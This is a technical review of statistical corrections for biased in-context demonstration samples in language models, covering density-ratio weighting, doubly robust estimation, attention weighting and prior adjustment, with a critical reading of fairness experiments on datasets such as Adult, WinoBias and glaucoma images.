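Shimodaira showed in 2000 how to correct for covariate shift with the density ratio

δ(x) = p_target(x) / p_sample(x)

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, give the identity behind the method. The average of any quantity g(x, y) in the target population equals the average of δ(x) · g(x, y) in the sampled population. The identity fails if the target population includes inputs that the sample can never contain.

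Weighting again reduces precision. Raising the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1 limits this loss by pulling the weights towards each other. The table applies this to the earlier prompt with seven high earners and one low earner, where the lender approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners, and the target population has equal numbers of each.

| λ | Weight of a high earner | Weight of the low earner | Average weighted approval rate | Effective sample size |
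|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1 | 1 | 73% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 2 | 64% | 6.6 |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.57 | 4 | 50% | 3.5 |

At full correction, one person supplies half the evidence. Zhang and colleagues average over several values of λ because the best value depends on unknowns such as the noise in the answers. They also show that a correctly specified model needs no weights. For example, a model that treats high and low earners separately will get both rates right on average, whatever the mix. Importance weighting compensates for a model that is too coarse to do this, as a language model with eight demonstrations may well be.

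The ratio can also grow without limit where the sample has little data. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) first estimate the ratio of the target to a mixture of the target and the sample, δ/(αδ + 1 − α). With α = 0.5, this ratio can't exceed 2, and the low earner's ratio of 4 becomes 1.6. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight.

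Weighting is harder with text because the inputs are embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. A change in the writing style of loan notes would alter the weights and make the estimate less precise, even if style had no bearing on approval. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* therefore estimates the ratio in a representation with fewer dimensions, which a network learns by keeping the information that predicts the answer. If the network discards something relevant, the correction will be wrong as well.

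### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting ignores what a developer might already be able to predict about the records left out. Robins and colleagues combined the two kinds of information in 1994. In Zhao's notation, with mᵢ for the predicted answer and Sᵢ equal to 1 for sampled records and 0 for the rest, the estimator is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ mᵢ + (Sᵢ / πᵢ) · (yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

The sum now starts with a prediction for every record in the population, then corrects the total using the weighted errors on the sampled records. Suppose a poor model predicts a 60% chance of approval for everyone in group A. Its errors on the examples in the prompt are 0.4 for each of the six approvals and −0.6 for each of the two refusals. Weighting these errors by 1/0.012 and 1/0.004 respectively, adding them up and dividing by 1,000 gives −0.10, which lowers the estimate from 60% to the correct 50%.

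The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it will be right on average, at least in large samples, if either the predictions or the inclusion probabilities are right. But good predictions can make up for wrong probabilities only under selection on inputs. Under selection on outcomes, the developer needs to know how the answer affected inclusion. If the developer has the right prediction for group A, 50%, but wrongly believes that every record had the same inclusion probability, 0.008, the estimate comes out at 75%. The prediction errors no longer cancel, because the retriever picked approved applicants more often than identical rejected ones.

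### What breaks when the sample is a prompt

Top-*k* retrieval is deterministic. If it selects eight records from a pool of 1,000, the eight nearest the query have an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 992 have a probability of 0. This violates positivity and makes inverse-probability weights useless, because every record in the prompt gets a weight of 1 and weighting the missing records would require dividing by zero.

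Researchers who evaluate search and recommendation systems know this problem well. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give the example of a website that could order three items in six ways but always shows the same order. To predict how a new system would do, an analyst weights the logged results by each order's probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. If the new system would show the logged order 10% of the time, that order gets a weight of 0.1. The other five have no defined weight, and the estimate counts any benefit to users from them as zero. Tanaka and colleagues address this by using clicks, which remain partly random even when the order is fixed. A retriever that copies records into a prompt has no comparable source of randomness.

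One could instead average over queries, since a record not retrieved for one query may be among the top eight for another. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (2020) takes a related approach for web search, using probabilities that account for how the system chooses what to display. Averaging can correct a statistic that a developer computes over thousands of logged prompts, but it does little for the current applicant, whose prompt still contains only the eight nearest records.

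Small samples are a problem even for a retriever that picks demonstrations at random. If each of eight demonstrations has a 75% chance of being an approval, about one prompt in ten will have no refusals, and weighting can't correct for this because it only adjusts the influence of records already in the prompt.

Ordinary language models also have no input for weights. A developer could write "count this case three times" beside a refusal, but nothing in how these models work guarantees that the instruction would act as a weight of three. Copying the refusal three times would change how often each answer appears in the prompt without adding information. Tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on many datasets to predict for a new table by reading its labelled rows, lack this input too. Xia and colleagues report that the developers of TabPFN, a leading tabular model, recently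 added an experimental interface for sample weights, but that no released model supported it as of November 17, 2026.

Finally, the data needed for a correction may not exist. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that convenience samples come without known weights, so analysts have to construct the weights themselves. Most example pools are convenience samples. If the retriever's selections vary with an applicant's ethnicity and the pool doesn't record ethnicity, the developer can't weight by it or check whether a correction has worked.

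### Where a correction can enter

The earliest opportunity for correction is in the retriever, where a developer who controls the code can replace the fixed top eight with a random draw and log each record's probability of selection. If the system keeps the seven nearest records and fills the last place at random from the other 993, every record has a chance of selection, so positivity holds. But the random record gets a weight of 993 and the others a weight of 1, which reduces the effective sample size to 1.01. If the examples should represent only the 40 nearest records, drawing eight of those at random works much better. Each has a probability of 0.2, so the weights are equal and the effective sample size stays at eight.

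Quotas and resampling correct the prompt itself, so they can be used with any language model without access to its internals. The developer does need control of the retriever and a record of the relevant group or outcome. For group A, the developer could take the 200 records that the retriever favoured, 150 of them approvals, and draw eight, making each refusal three times as likely to be picked as each approval. The prompt would then contain four of each on average, while a quota would guarantee four of each every time. However, an even split is right only because the true approval rate is 50%. If the lender approved one applicant in ten, an even split would distort the rate in a new way, and no set of eight records could match it exactly, since the closest possible rates are 0% and 12.5%.

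With access to the model's internals, one can weight the attention scores. In the version that Xia and colleagues use, the share of attention that goes to example *i* is

αᵢ = Wᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σ Wₜ exp(sₜ)

where sᵢ is the usual score and Wᵢ is the sample weight. This is a weighted Nadaraya–Watson average. It amounts to adding the logarithm of the weight to the score, so refusals that should count three times as much get an extra 1.1.

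*Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) describes two ways to do something similar in a language model. One rescales the attention weights after the model has computed them, which has the same effect on the balance between demonstrations. The other multiplies each example's key, the list of numbers that the model compares with the current position, by the weight. This isn't equivalent to inverse probability weighting, because it turns exp(s) into exp(ws). A weight of 3 would multiply the attention on an example with a score of 1 by about 7.4 before normalization, leave an example with a score of 0 unchanged, and reduce the attention on one with a score of −1. The second method may still improve accuracy.

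For regression, Xia and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with weighted attention can learn to use the weights so that its excess squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and s measures the smoothness of the true function. No method can beat that rate across all such functions. The error falls slowly when there are many features. With ten features and s = 2, ten times as many examples roughly halve it. The proof assumes that every region of the input space has some examples and that pretraining covered similar weighted tasks. An off-the-shelf language model has not had this pretraining, so editing its attention has no comparable guarantee.

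A developer who can only send prompts and read the results can average over several of them:

p(y | x) = Σ P_g · p(y | x, C_g)

C_g is a prompt with examples from group g, and P_g is that group's share of the target population. If the model gives a patient a 60% chance of some condition with group A's examples and 40% with group B's, and the groups make up 70% and 30% of patients, the weighted average is 54%. This method needs a separate model call for each group, and either probabilities or repeated answers to average. The model doesn't have to handle the weights itself. But the groups have to be defined by inputs. If one prompt held only approved applicants and the other only refused ones, the model might give approval chances close to 100% and 0%, and with equal weights the average would be near 50% for every applicant, regardless of income.

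The last opportunity comes after the model has answered. If the mix of answers has changed but cases with the same answer look as they did before, Bayes' rule gives the adjusted probability:

p_new(y | x) = [ p_old(y | x) · q_new(y) / q_old(y) ] / Σ [ p_old(y′ | x) · q_new(y′) / q_old(y′) ]

Here q_old and q_new are the old and new shares of each answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose a model has picked up the 75% approval rate and gives one applicant in group A a 90% chance of approval, or odds of 9 to 1. Moving the base rate from 75% to 50% divides the odds by 3, which leaves 3 to 1, or 75%. The developer should adjust only group A, because the same change would turn a correct 50% into 25% in group B, where the retriever had no preference.

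The hard part is knowing q_old. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) warns that the proportions in training data need not match the prior that a model effectively uses. The same caution applies to demonstrations, so the prompt's own mix may not match q_old. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, estimate an "implicit prior" by averaging the model's predictions over a set of unlabelled cases. If q_new is also unknown, they start from the implicit prior, adjust every prediction for the new cases, take the average as a better estimate of the new mix, and repeat until the estimate settles. Poorly calibrated predictions can make this procedure inaccurate, and no rescaling can recover an answer to which the model gave a probability of zero.

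*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) estimates q_old by having the prompted model write 100 new inputs and averaging its predictions for them. It also tests whether this kind of adjustment suits in-context learning. With four film reviews as demonstrations, GPT-2 XL, a small and now very old model, usually ranked the positive review higher in more than 95% of positive-negative pairs, whatever the mix of examples. Its F1 score, which depends on where the model draws the line between the two classes, barely reached 0.8. The model could tell the reviews apart but had the wrong base rate, the kind of error the formula can fix.

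The method assumes for q_new that all answers are equally common. This is harmless for a balanced test set but could do damage in lending. If the true approval rate were 10% and the model estimated it correctly, the adjustment would raise an average applicant's predicted chance of approval from 10% to 50%.

### Biases learned in pretraining

All the corrections to the sample change what the demonstrations imply. In the Bayesian account, that is only one part of the prediction:

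estimate = (n₀ · p₀ + n · ȳ) / (n₀ + n)

p₀ is the rate that the model expects from pretraining, n₀ is the number of cases that this expectation is worth, and ȳ is the approval rate among n demonstrations. Quotas, resampling and weights can correct ȳ, but they leave p₀ and n₀ alone.

In the earlier example with a prior worth 100 cases, eight balanced demonstrations raised the estimate for group B only from 30% to 31%. Raising it to 45% would take 300 balanced demonstrations. Even deliberately skewing the prompt, so that all eight demonstrations were approvals, would raise it only to 35%.

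Adjusting the output can correct for more, because the model's average prediction reflects pretraining as well as the prompt. A developer who finds that the model predicts 31% for group B, and knows that the right rate is 50%, can apply the formula to that group's predictions. This requires a trustworthy rate for each group. If the lender's past decisions were discriminatory, matching their rates will reproduce the discrimination. The adjustment also shifts every applicant's prediction in the group in the same direction and keeps the applicants in the same order, so if the model learned in pretraining to misinterpret job titles or addresses common in group B, it will still rank the wrong applicants first.

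## Experiments that set the make-up of the examples by hand

The most direct way to test whether the choice of examples makes a model's answers less fair is to change only the people in the examples and compare the predictions. Most studies of this kind use Adult, a set of records from the 1994 US census, and ask a model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

### Prompts that contain only women

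Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested five models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic. Besides Adult, they used Credit, which contains records of credit card customers in Taiwan. The task in Credit is to predict whether a customer will miss the next payment. They treated women as the minority group in both datasets.

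Their prompts usually had eight demonstrations. In the balanced mix, half were women and half men, and each sex had equal numbers with each outcome. A second mix had eight women, four with each outcome. The third had eight women, all with the same outcome.

The Adult test set had 512 people, 128 for each combination of sex and income, so a perfect model would predict a high income for half of the women and half of the men. With no examples, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 15% of women and 38% of men, a demographic parity ratio of 0.41. Balanced examples raised these rates to about 31% and 48%, and the ratio to 0.65. With only women in the prompt, the rates were about 33% and 49%, and the ratio was 0.68. Accuracy rose from 69% to 73% with either mix. The third mix, women who all had the same income level, had a ratio of 0.67, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that level was high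 or low.

Most of the gain therefore came from having examples at all, and the switch to women only added 0.03. The other models varied more:

| Model and data | No examples | Balanced | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Adult | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Adult (four examples) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Adult (four examples) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| text-davinci-003, Credit | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
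| GPT-3.5, Credit | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Credit | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Women-only prompts were fairer than balanced ones in five of the six rows, but some of the margins are tiny. For GPT-3.5 on Credit, for example, the gap between the sexes shrank from eight to six predictions per 256 people. Claude 3 Sonnet, however, was fairest with no examples, when its accuracy was only 66%, and least fair with women only, when its accuracy was 75%.

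Only the first row is an average over several draws of examples. Women-only prompts had the higher ratio in all five draws, but by less than 0.005 in three of them and by 0.06 and 0.08 in the other two. The paper's standard errors are too small, apparently because the standard deviation was divided by 5 instead of √5. The average lead is 0.03, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

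### Changing only the stated sex

A second experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to isolating a cause. They took eight women and eight men from one draw and changed the stated sex in each record. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 then predicted a high income for people in the test set, calculated from the reported true and false positive rates.

| Records in the prompt | Stated sex | Women predicted high | Men predicted high | Parity ratio |
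|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Female | 36% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Women's | Male | 33% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Men's | Female | 24% | 41% | 0.59 |
| Men's | Male | 21% | 41% | 0.51 |

Relabelling the women as men, with nothing else in the prompt changed, lowered the ratio from 0.71 to 0.59, so the model was using the stated sex. Swapping the women's records for men's records but keeping the label "female" lowered the ratio by just as much. The rest of the record therefore mattered about as much as the sex label.

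One reason may be that the records also listed relationships such as "husband" and "wife", which would reveal most people's sex anyway. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, found something similar when they gave GPT-3.5 no examples and removed sex from the Adult records. The gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.48 to 0.27, so more than half remained.

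The relabelling test used only one draw, one of the two in which women-only prompts had done clearly better than balanced ones, so a different set of eight women might have produced a smaller effect.

### Searching for better demonstrations

Two sets of eight women can give such different results that searching for a good set may help. Hu and colleagues built a method for this called FCG (Fairness via Clustering-Genetic). It sorts the training records into four groups by sex and income, splits each group into eight clusters of similar records, and keeps the five records nearest the centre of each cluster, which leaves 160 candidates.

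FCG then draws trial prompts from the candidates and tests them on a small validation set of labelled cases. It scores each prompt by combining the improvements in F1 and in an equalized odds ratio over using no examples. A record's score is the average for the prompts that included it. The process runs for ten rounds, and records with higher scores are more likely to be drawn in the next round. The final prompt uses the highest-scoring records from the groups the developer chooses.

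With eight examples chosen this way, GPT-3.5 had a parity ratio of 0.89 on Adult when all the examples were women, and 0.77 with either a balanced mix or only men. Its accuracy with the women-only prompt was 78%. The men-only prompt had a higher ratio than prompts of randomly chosen women, which had averaged 0.68. When FCG chose half of a women-only prompt by score and the rest at random, the ratio was about 0.82. With four examples, Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 0.78 for the women-only prompt, 0.73 for the balanced mix and 0.53 for the men-only prompt.

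These results come from single runs of a method that selects examples directly for fairness. The study doesn't compare FCG with a simple random search that tests as many prompts on the validation set and keeps the best, so it's hard to know how much the clustering and scoring contribute. FCG also keeps records because they improve the model's answers, whether or not they represent the population, so it isn't a statistical correction of the sample.

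### Why would leaving men out help?

Sampling theory gives no reason to expect women-only prompts to outperform balanced ones. Balanced prompts match the test set's gender mix exactly. Women-only prompts give every man zero chance of being included, which violates positivity.

The examples may offset the prior that the model learned in pretraining. GPT-3.5 started with a rate of 15% for women, far below the 50% in the test set. In the Bayesian account, eight examples of women with a 50% rate should raise that estimate more than four would. If so, the best make-up of the prompt would depend more on the model's bias than on the population.

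Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with 50 random examples from the Adult dataset, with every income label flipped so that high earners were labelled as low earners and vice versa. The gap in true positive rates fell to 0.04, from 0.48 with no examples, but predictive performance also fell sharply. Because the labels were false, they can't have given the model more accurate information about the population, but they could have cancelled a bias.

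Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, controlled the share of positive examples more precisely, setting it separately for women and men at values from 10% to 100%. The examples in each prompt were people of the same sex as the person in the query, chosen for their similarity to that person. With Llama 3 8B on the Adult dataset, raising the share for women increased their rate of positive predictions until it exceeded the rate for men. The labels were the model's own earlier predictions, so the examples contained no new facts about people's incomes.

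The best of the 36 combinations raised Mistral 7B's parity ratio on Adult from 0.36 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. That result is somewhat inflated, because Cherepanova and colleagues chose the combination using parity measured on the test set. The method also depended on picking examples by similarity. When they picked examples at random with the same shares, they saw no clear trend.

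But offsetting doesn't explain everything Hu and colleagues found. If GPT-3.5 had learned a separate rate for each sex, its predictions for men should have fallen back towards 38% once the prompt contained no men, but they stayed at about 49%. The examples of women evidently raised predictions for everyone. Pooling all eight examples would produce this effect, but it wouldn't explain why the predictions were fairer when the examples were all women than when they were a balanced mix.

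*DecodingTrust* (2023) adds another complication. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 200 Adult records in which women and men were equally likely to have high incomes. The prompts had 32 examples, and the gap between the share of high earners among the men and among the women was 0, 0.5 or 1. At a gap of 1, every man in the prompt was a high earner and every woman a low earner. These are the demographic parity differences, where 0 means parity:

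| Model | No examples | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The most extreme examples made both models less fair than balanced examples did. But a gap of 0.5 was almost harmless, and both models were fairer with it than with no examples. Examples that agree with a stereotype shouldn't offset it, so some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from showing the model how to do the task. With only 200 test cases, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

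Offsetting a bias can also overshoot. In another *DecodingTrust* test, men in the test set were 50 percentage points more likely than women to have high incomes. GPT-4 predicted a gap of 71 points with no examples and 30 points with 32 balanced examples, and its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 75%. The equalized odds difference, which measures the gap in error rates between men and women, improved from 0.95 to 0.13. Whether the balanced prompt helped therefore depends on whether the developer wants equal error rates or accurate predictions.

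Offsetting is therefore the best available explanation for why deliberately unrepresentative examples can improve parity. The extra benefit of leaving men out of the examples is too small and uncertain to need a separate explanation.

### How much of the model's own bias survives

If examples can offset a model's original bias, that bias should shrink as the examples provide more evidence against it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bias after Prompting* using WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was free", for example, the model has to say who "she" is. For each of 40 occupations, they took the rate at which the model chose it for male pronouns and subtracted the rate for female pronouns. The average size of these differences is the model's overall bias.

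They also measured the same preferences when the model continued a sentence, with no question or examples. The correlation between the two sets of 40 scores shows whether the model kept the same pattern of stereotypes after prompting. This correlation was at least 0.94 in the main tests on Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models.

Sivakumar and colleagues then varied the examples for Llama 3 8B. They used 20 to 100 sentences that followed stereotypes, contradicted them, or mixed the two with ambiguous sentences whose correct answer was "Unknown". They also varied how often each occupation appeared. The results with 100 examples were:

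| Examples | Average bias | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Stereotypical | 30.6% | 0.97 |
| Mixed | 18.3% | 0.91 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 20.6% | 0.92 |
| Counter-stereotypical, with more from the most biased occupations | 15.1% | 0.91 |

The correlation never fell below 0.90 for any mix, and the paper treats this as strong evidence that bias persists. But the correlation measures only the pattern of bias across occupations, so it wouldn't change if the bias for every occupation halved. In the last row, the average bias is 46% lower than with no examples, a substantial improvement.

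These results fit the Bayesian account's weighted average of prior and prompt. If the examples carried no bias and had 46% of the weight, an average bias of 27.8% would fall to 15.0% and the correlation would stay at 1. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar average for a different task, writing synthetic records. In all four open models tested, the share of Black people in the generated records rose linearly with their share in the prompt, and shifts in the prompt had more effect with 80 examples than with 20.

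A weighted average doesn't explain why the mixed examples reduced bias more than the purely counter-stereotypical ones. The mixed examples probably did so by teaching Llama to answer "Unknown" more often. Its accuracy on unambiguous sentences was 83% with the mixed examples, compared with 95% with no examples.

Direct statements changed the pattern more than examples did. When Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that most people in each occupation were of the less usual sex, the correlation became −0.47 and the average bias fell to 9.3%. Replacing "most" with "all" reversed the pattern further but raised the average bias to 18.1%. On Falcon 40B, even the "all" version left the correlation at 0.87. None of the methods they tried worked on every model.

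### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the women-only comparison on a model released in 2026. The closest later test is *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet medical images to diagnose. The newest of these models dates from October 2024, and all three are far behind current ones.

Xu and colleagues varied how often the example photographs of skin lesions from light-skinned and dark-skinned patients were malignant. The models' predictions shifted in the same direction, with differences between the groups of up to 30 percentage points. For chest X-rays from women and men, the largest difference was only about 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the models could easily recognise skin type but were poor at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray. A kernel average would also produce smaller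 differences between groups that it could not easily tell apart.

They also held the malignancy rate steady in the examples and varied only the patients' skin type. GPT-4o's F1 score rose for dark-skinned patients and fell for light-skinned ones, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy at almost the same rate for both groups. With balanced examples, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark-skinned patients, although the true rates were equal. Gemini's gap without examples was about 20 points in the same direction, and balanced examples reduced it slightly. The test set had only 104 images.

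*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern on Adult with race as the protected characteristic. Without examples, VaultGemma-1B and the models compared with it were no more accurate than chance and had almost no racial gap. Examples made them more accurate but introduced racial bias, regardless of how the examples were chosen. Claude 3 Sonnet changed in the same way on Adult, but GPT-3.5 was inaccurate and unfair without examples and became more accurate and fairer with them. Whether examples make a model fairer seems to depend largely on how biased it is without them, which has to be measured again for current models.

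## Comparisons of ordinary selection rules

Developers who retrieve examples rarely set the mix of groups in the prompt. They pick a selection rule because it is simple or makes the answers more accurate, and the rule and the pool of examples determine the mix. One rule might still leave smaller gaps between groups than another.

### Six strategies on three text tasks

Aguirre and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 12 models, all from 2023 or earlier. They compared how the models did at identifying women's and men's occupations from their biographies, and the mood of tweets by writers of African American and Standard American English. The models also had to judge whether posts were toxic, and there the comparison was between the racial groups the posts targeted.

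One strategy used no examples, and the other five each chose ten. Two of the five were random selection and similarity search. A diversity rule sorted the pool into ten clusters and took the item nearest the centre of each. An own-group rule drew at random from the same group as the person in the query, and a balanced rule drew equally from every group.

Adding random examples improved performance about 70% of the time and made predictions less fair about 60% of the time, though the full results show 64% (23 of 36 comparisons) for both. Some of these comparisons mean little because the model couldn't do the task without examples. On the biographies, the small model Alpaca-7B had an F1 score of 2 out of 100 and a nearly perfect fairness score with no examples. With random examples, its F1 score rose to 77 and its fairness score fell to 78. Fairness fell in nine of the 14 comparisons where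 the model beat random guessing both with and without examples, a split that could easily occur by chance.

Aguirre and colleagues' average scores don't support their conclusion that the own-group rule did worst overall in both performance and fairness. Across all 12 models, it was the least fair rule only on the tweets. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for the four models they name as the best performers: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, Flan-UL2 and Llama2-13B-chat.

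| Examples | Toxic posts | Biographies | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Random | 22.7 | 13.9 | 2.6 |
| Similarity | 24.4 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Diversity | 29.2 | 13.7 | 4.5 |
| Own group | 14.9 | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Balanced | 19.5 | 12.6 | 3.1 |

For these models, the own-group rule left the smallest gap on toxic posts and was never the worst. Much of its lead on toxic posts comes from Llama2-13B-chat, whose gap was 7 points with own-group examples and 29 with random ones. Without that model, the own-group rule leads the balanced rule by only 2 points.

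Similarity search gave these four models the best average F1 score. It also left the smallest fairness gaps of any rule on biographies and tweets, but on toxic posts, the third task, it left a larger gap than random selection.

Selecting examples by similarity may have an effect partly because of the groups it selects. About 80% of the biographies it retrieved matched the gender of the person in the query, so it already worked much like the own-group rule. But when Aguirre and colleagues combined the two rules by taking only the nearest biographies of the same gender, performance often fell sharply. Taking varied examples from the same group often improved both performance and fairness.

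They also point out that anyone with thousands of labelled examples could train a model instead. They trained BERTweet, a small language model, on the toxic posts with a penalty for unfairness. It had an F1 score of 73 and a gap of 13 points, better on both measures than any row of the table. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional machine learning with in-context learning by GPT-4o-mini and found similar results. On records about income, credit and reoffending, the conventional methods were on average 11% more accurate and 48% to 60% fairer, depending on the measure.

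### Similarity search on eye images

In their study of glaucoma diagnosis, Li and colleagues measured both how unbalanced the prompts were and the gaps in the model's accuracy. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images and text, with eight examples in each prompt. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points, with the prompt's imbalance (the largest group's share minus the smallest group's) in brackets.

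| Examples | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 (11) | 5.6 (67) | 8.5 (86) |
| Similarity | 65.3% | 3.2 (12) | 4.2 (66) | 15.0 (82) |
| Clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 (0) | 3.6 (75) | 12.7 (75) |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Of the three ordinary rules, similarity search had the highest accuracy and the largest ethnicity gap. It got only three more of the 1,000 test images right than random selection did. The ethnicity gaps are also uncertain because the smallest group may have few patients. With three groups and an imbalance of 86 points, that group can make up at most 4.6% of randomly chosen examples. If the test set has a similar mix, the group has at most about 46 patients, and three diagnoses could account for the difference between gaps of 15.0 and 8.5 points. With another model, LLaVA-Med,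 random selection had an ethnicity gap of 28 points.

Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the imbalance of the prompts and the accuracy gap, and conclude that unbalanced examples directly cause unfairness. The correlation was calculated from nine points, one for each combination of three rules and three attributes, and recalculating it from the figures in the table gives 0.65. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reported 0.67 would run from 0.01 to 0.92.

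The data points behind the overall correlation between prompt imbalance and the gap between the best and worst groups aren't independent, because the same three attributes recur under every selection rule. For race, the cluster rule had the most unbalanced prompts but the smallest gap, and for ethnicity the same was true of random selection. The overall correlation is positive mainly because gender has low imbalance and small gaps, while ethnicity has high imbalance and large gaps. But ethnicity also has more groups, some of them tiny, which tends to widen the gap whatever the prompt contains.

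### A balanced alternative and its mislabelled results

Li and colleagues designed FADS (Fairness-Aware Demonstration Selection) to choose examples similar to the new case while balancing the groups. It sorts the pool into 64 clusters of similar cases and divides each cluster by diagnosis and by one attribute, such as gender. It keeps the clusters whose four subgroups are closest to equal in size. For each new patient, it then picks the two most similar cases from each subgroup: two women with glaucoma, two women without, two men with and two men without.

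FADS had the highest accuracy and the smallest ethnicity gap, but its race gap of 7.1 points was larger than that of every other rule that used examples, including similarity search (4.2). Its average gap across the three attributes was 5.7 points, compared with 6.1 for both random selection and clusters. That difference is too small to mean much in a test of this size.

The results also do not show that balance was what helped. The paper reports the make-up of prompts only for a variant of FADS that balances combinations of gender and race. Those prompts were perfectly balanced by gender and race, but had an ethnic imbalance of 88 points, the highest of any rule. If the main version's prompts were similar, FADS had the largest race gap of any rule with examples despite perfect racial balance, and the smallest ethnicity gap despite the worst ethnic balance.

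The paper's figures also conflict. A second table compares prompts of four and eight examples, and its eight-example rows should match the main results. But it lists the main table's figures for random selection (65.0% accuracy, with gaps of 4.1 points for gender and 5.6 for race) under "Similarity", and the figures for similarity (65.3%, 3.2 and 4.2) under "FADS". Li and colleagues cite the FADS row as evidence that FADS reduces racial disparity when the prompt has eight examples. If the main table's labels are right, ordinary similarity search produced that improvement.

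In another of their tests, FADS's race gap fell from 36.5 to 21.5 points when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 5,000 cases. This isn't clear evidence that FADS benefits from more data, because the gap with no examples also fell, from 34.9 to 23.3 points, and a model that uses no examples can't benefit from a larger pool. The test cases probably changed too.

### Does selecting examples amplify bias?

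Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Amplifier*, argue that accurate selection rules can still be biased, and that selecting examples strengthens false associations between groups and answers and can amplify a model's bias. For their main dataset, they filled templates with names and pronouns to make sentences such as "she feels happy", then had GPT-3.5 rewrite them to sound more natural. The resulting 8,640 sentences each express anger, fear, joy or sadness. The models, all old open-weight ones, had to name the emotion in a sentence, given examples from a pool of 400.

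Guo and colleagues tested two rules besides random selection and similarity search. One chose examples by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The other used a determinantal point process (DPP), which favours sets of examples that are relevant to the query but differ from one another. They repeated the tests with different random draws.

The table averages their results for four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences about women and sentences about men. The recall gap is the largest difference in true positive rates for any of the four emotions. Both are in percentage points.

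| Rule | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Expected by chance | Recall gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 16 | 16 |
| Perplexity | 83% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21 | 15 |
| Similarity | 87% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 16 | 14 |
| DPP | 90% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 13 | 13 |

The chance columns are rough estimates of the average gaps that a model with no gender bias would show. They assume 200 test sentences, the size of the study's development set, spread evenly across the sexes and emotions. The smallest nonzero error rate published for one model is 0.04, or 1 in 25, which also suggests about 25 sentences for each combination of sex and emotion. If these assumptions are right, only perplexity selection produced gaps clearly larger than chance.

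The first finding, that high accuracy doesn't guarantee low bias, is true of individual draws, since every rule produced some prompts that were both accurate and biased. Perplexity selection was also slightly more accurate than random selection, but more biased. On average, though, DPP was the most accurate rule and the least biased. This is partly arithmetic, since the largest possible accuracy gap between the two groups shrinks as accuracy for both approaches 100%.

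A second task, detecting toxic comments, gave contradictory results. Compared with random selection, DPP improved accuracy for all five models tested. The average gap in error rates, as the paper measures it, doubled from 7 to 14 points, while the recall gap fell from 6 to 4. If the only labels were "toxic" and "non-toxic", the paper's formulas should give the same value for both measures, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

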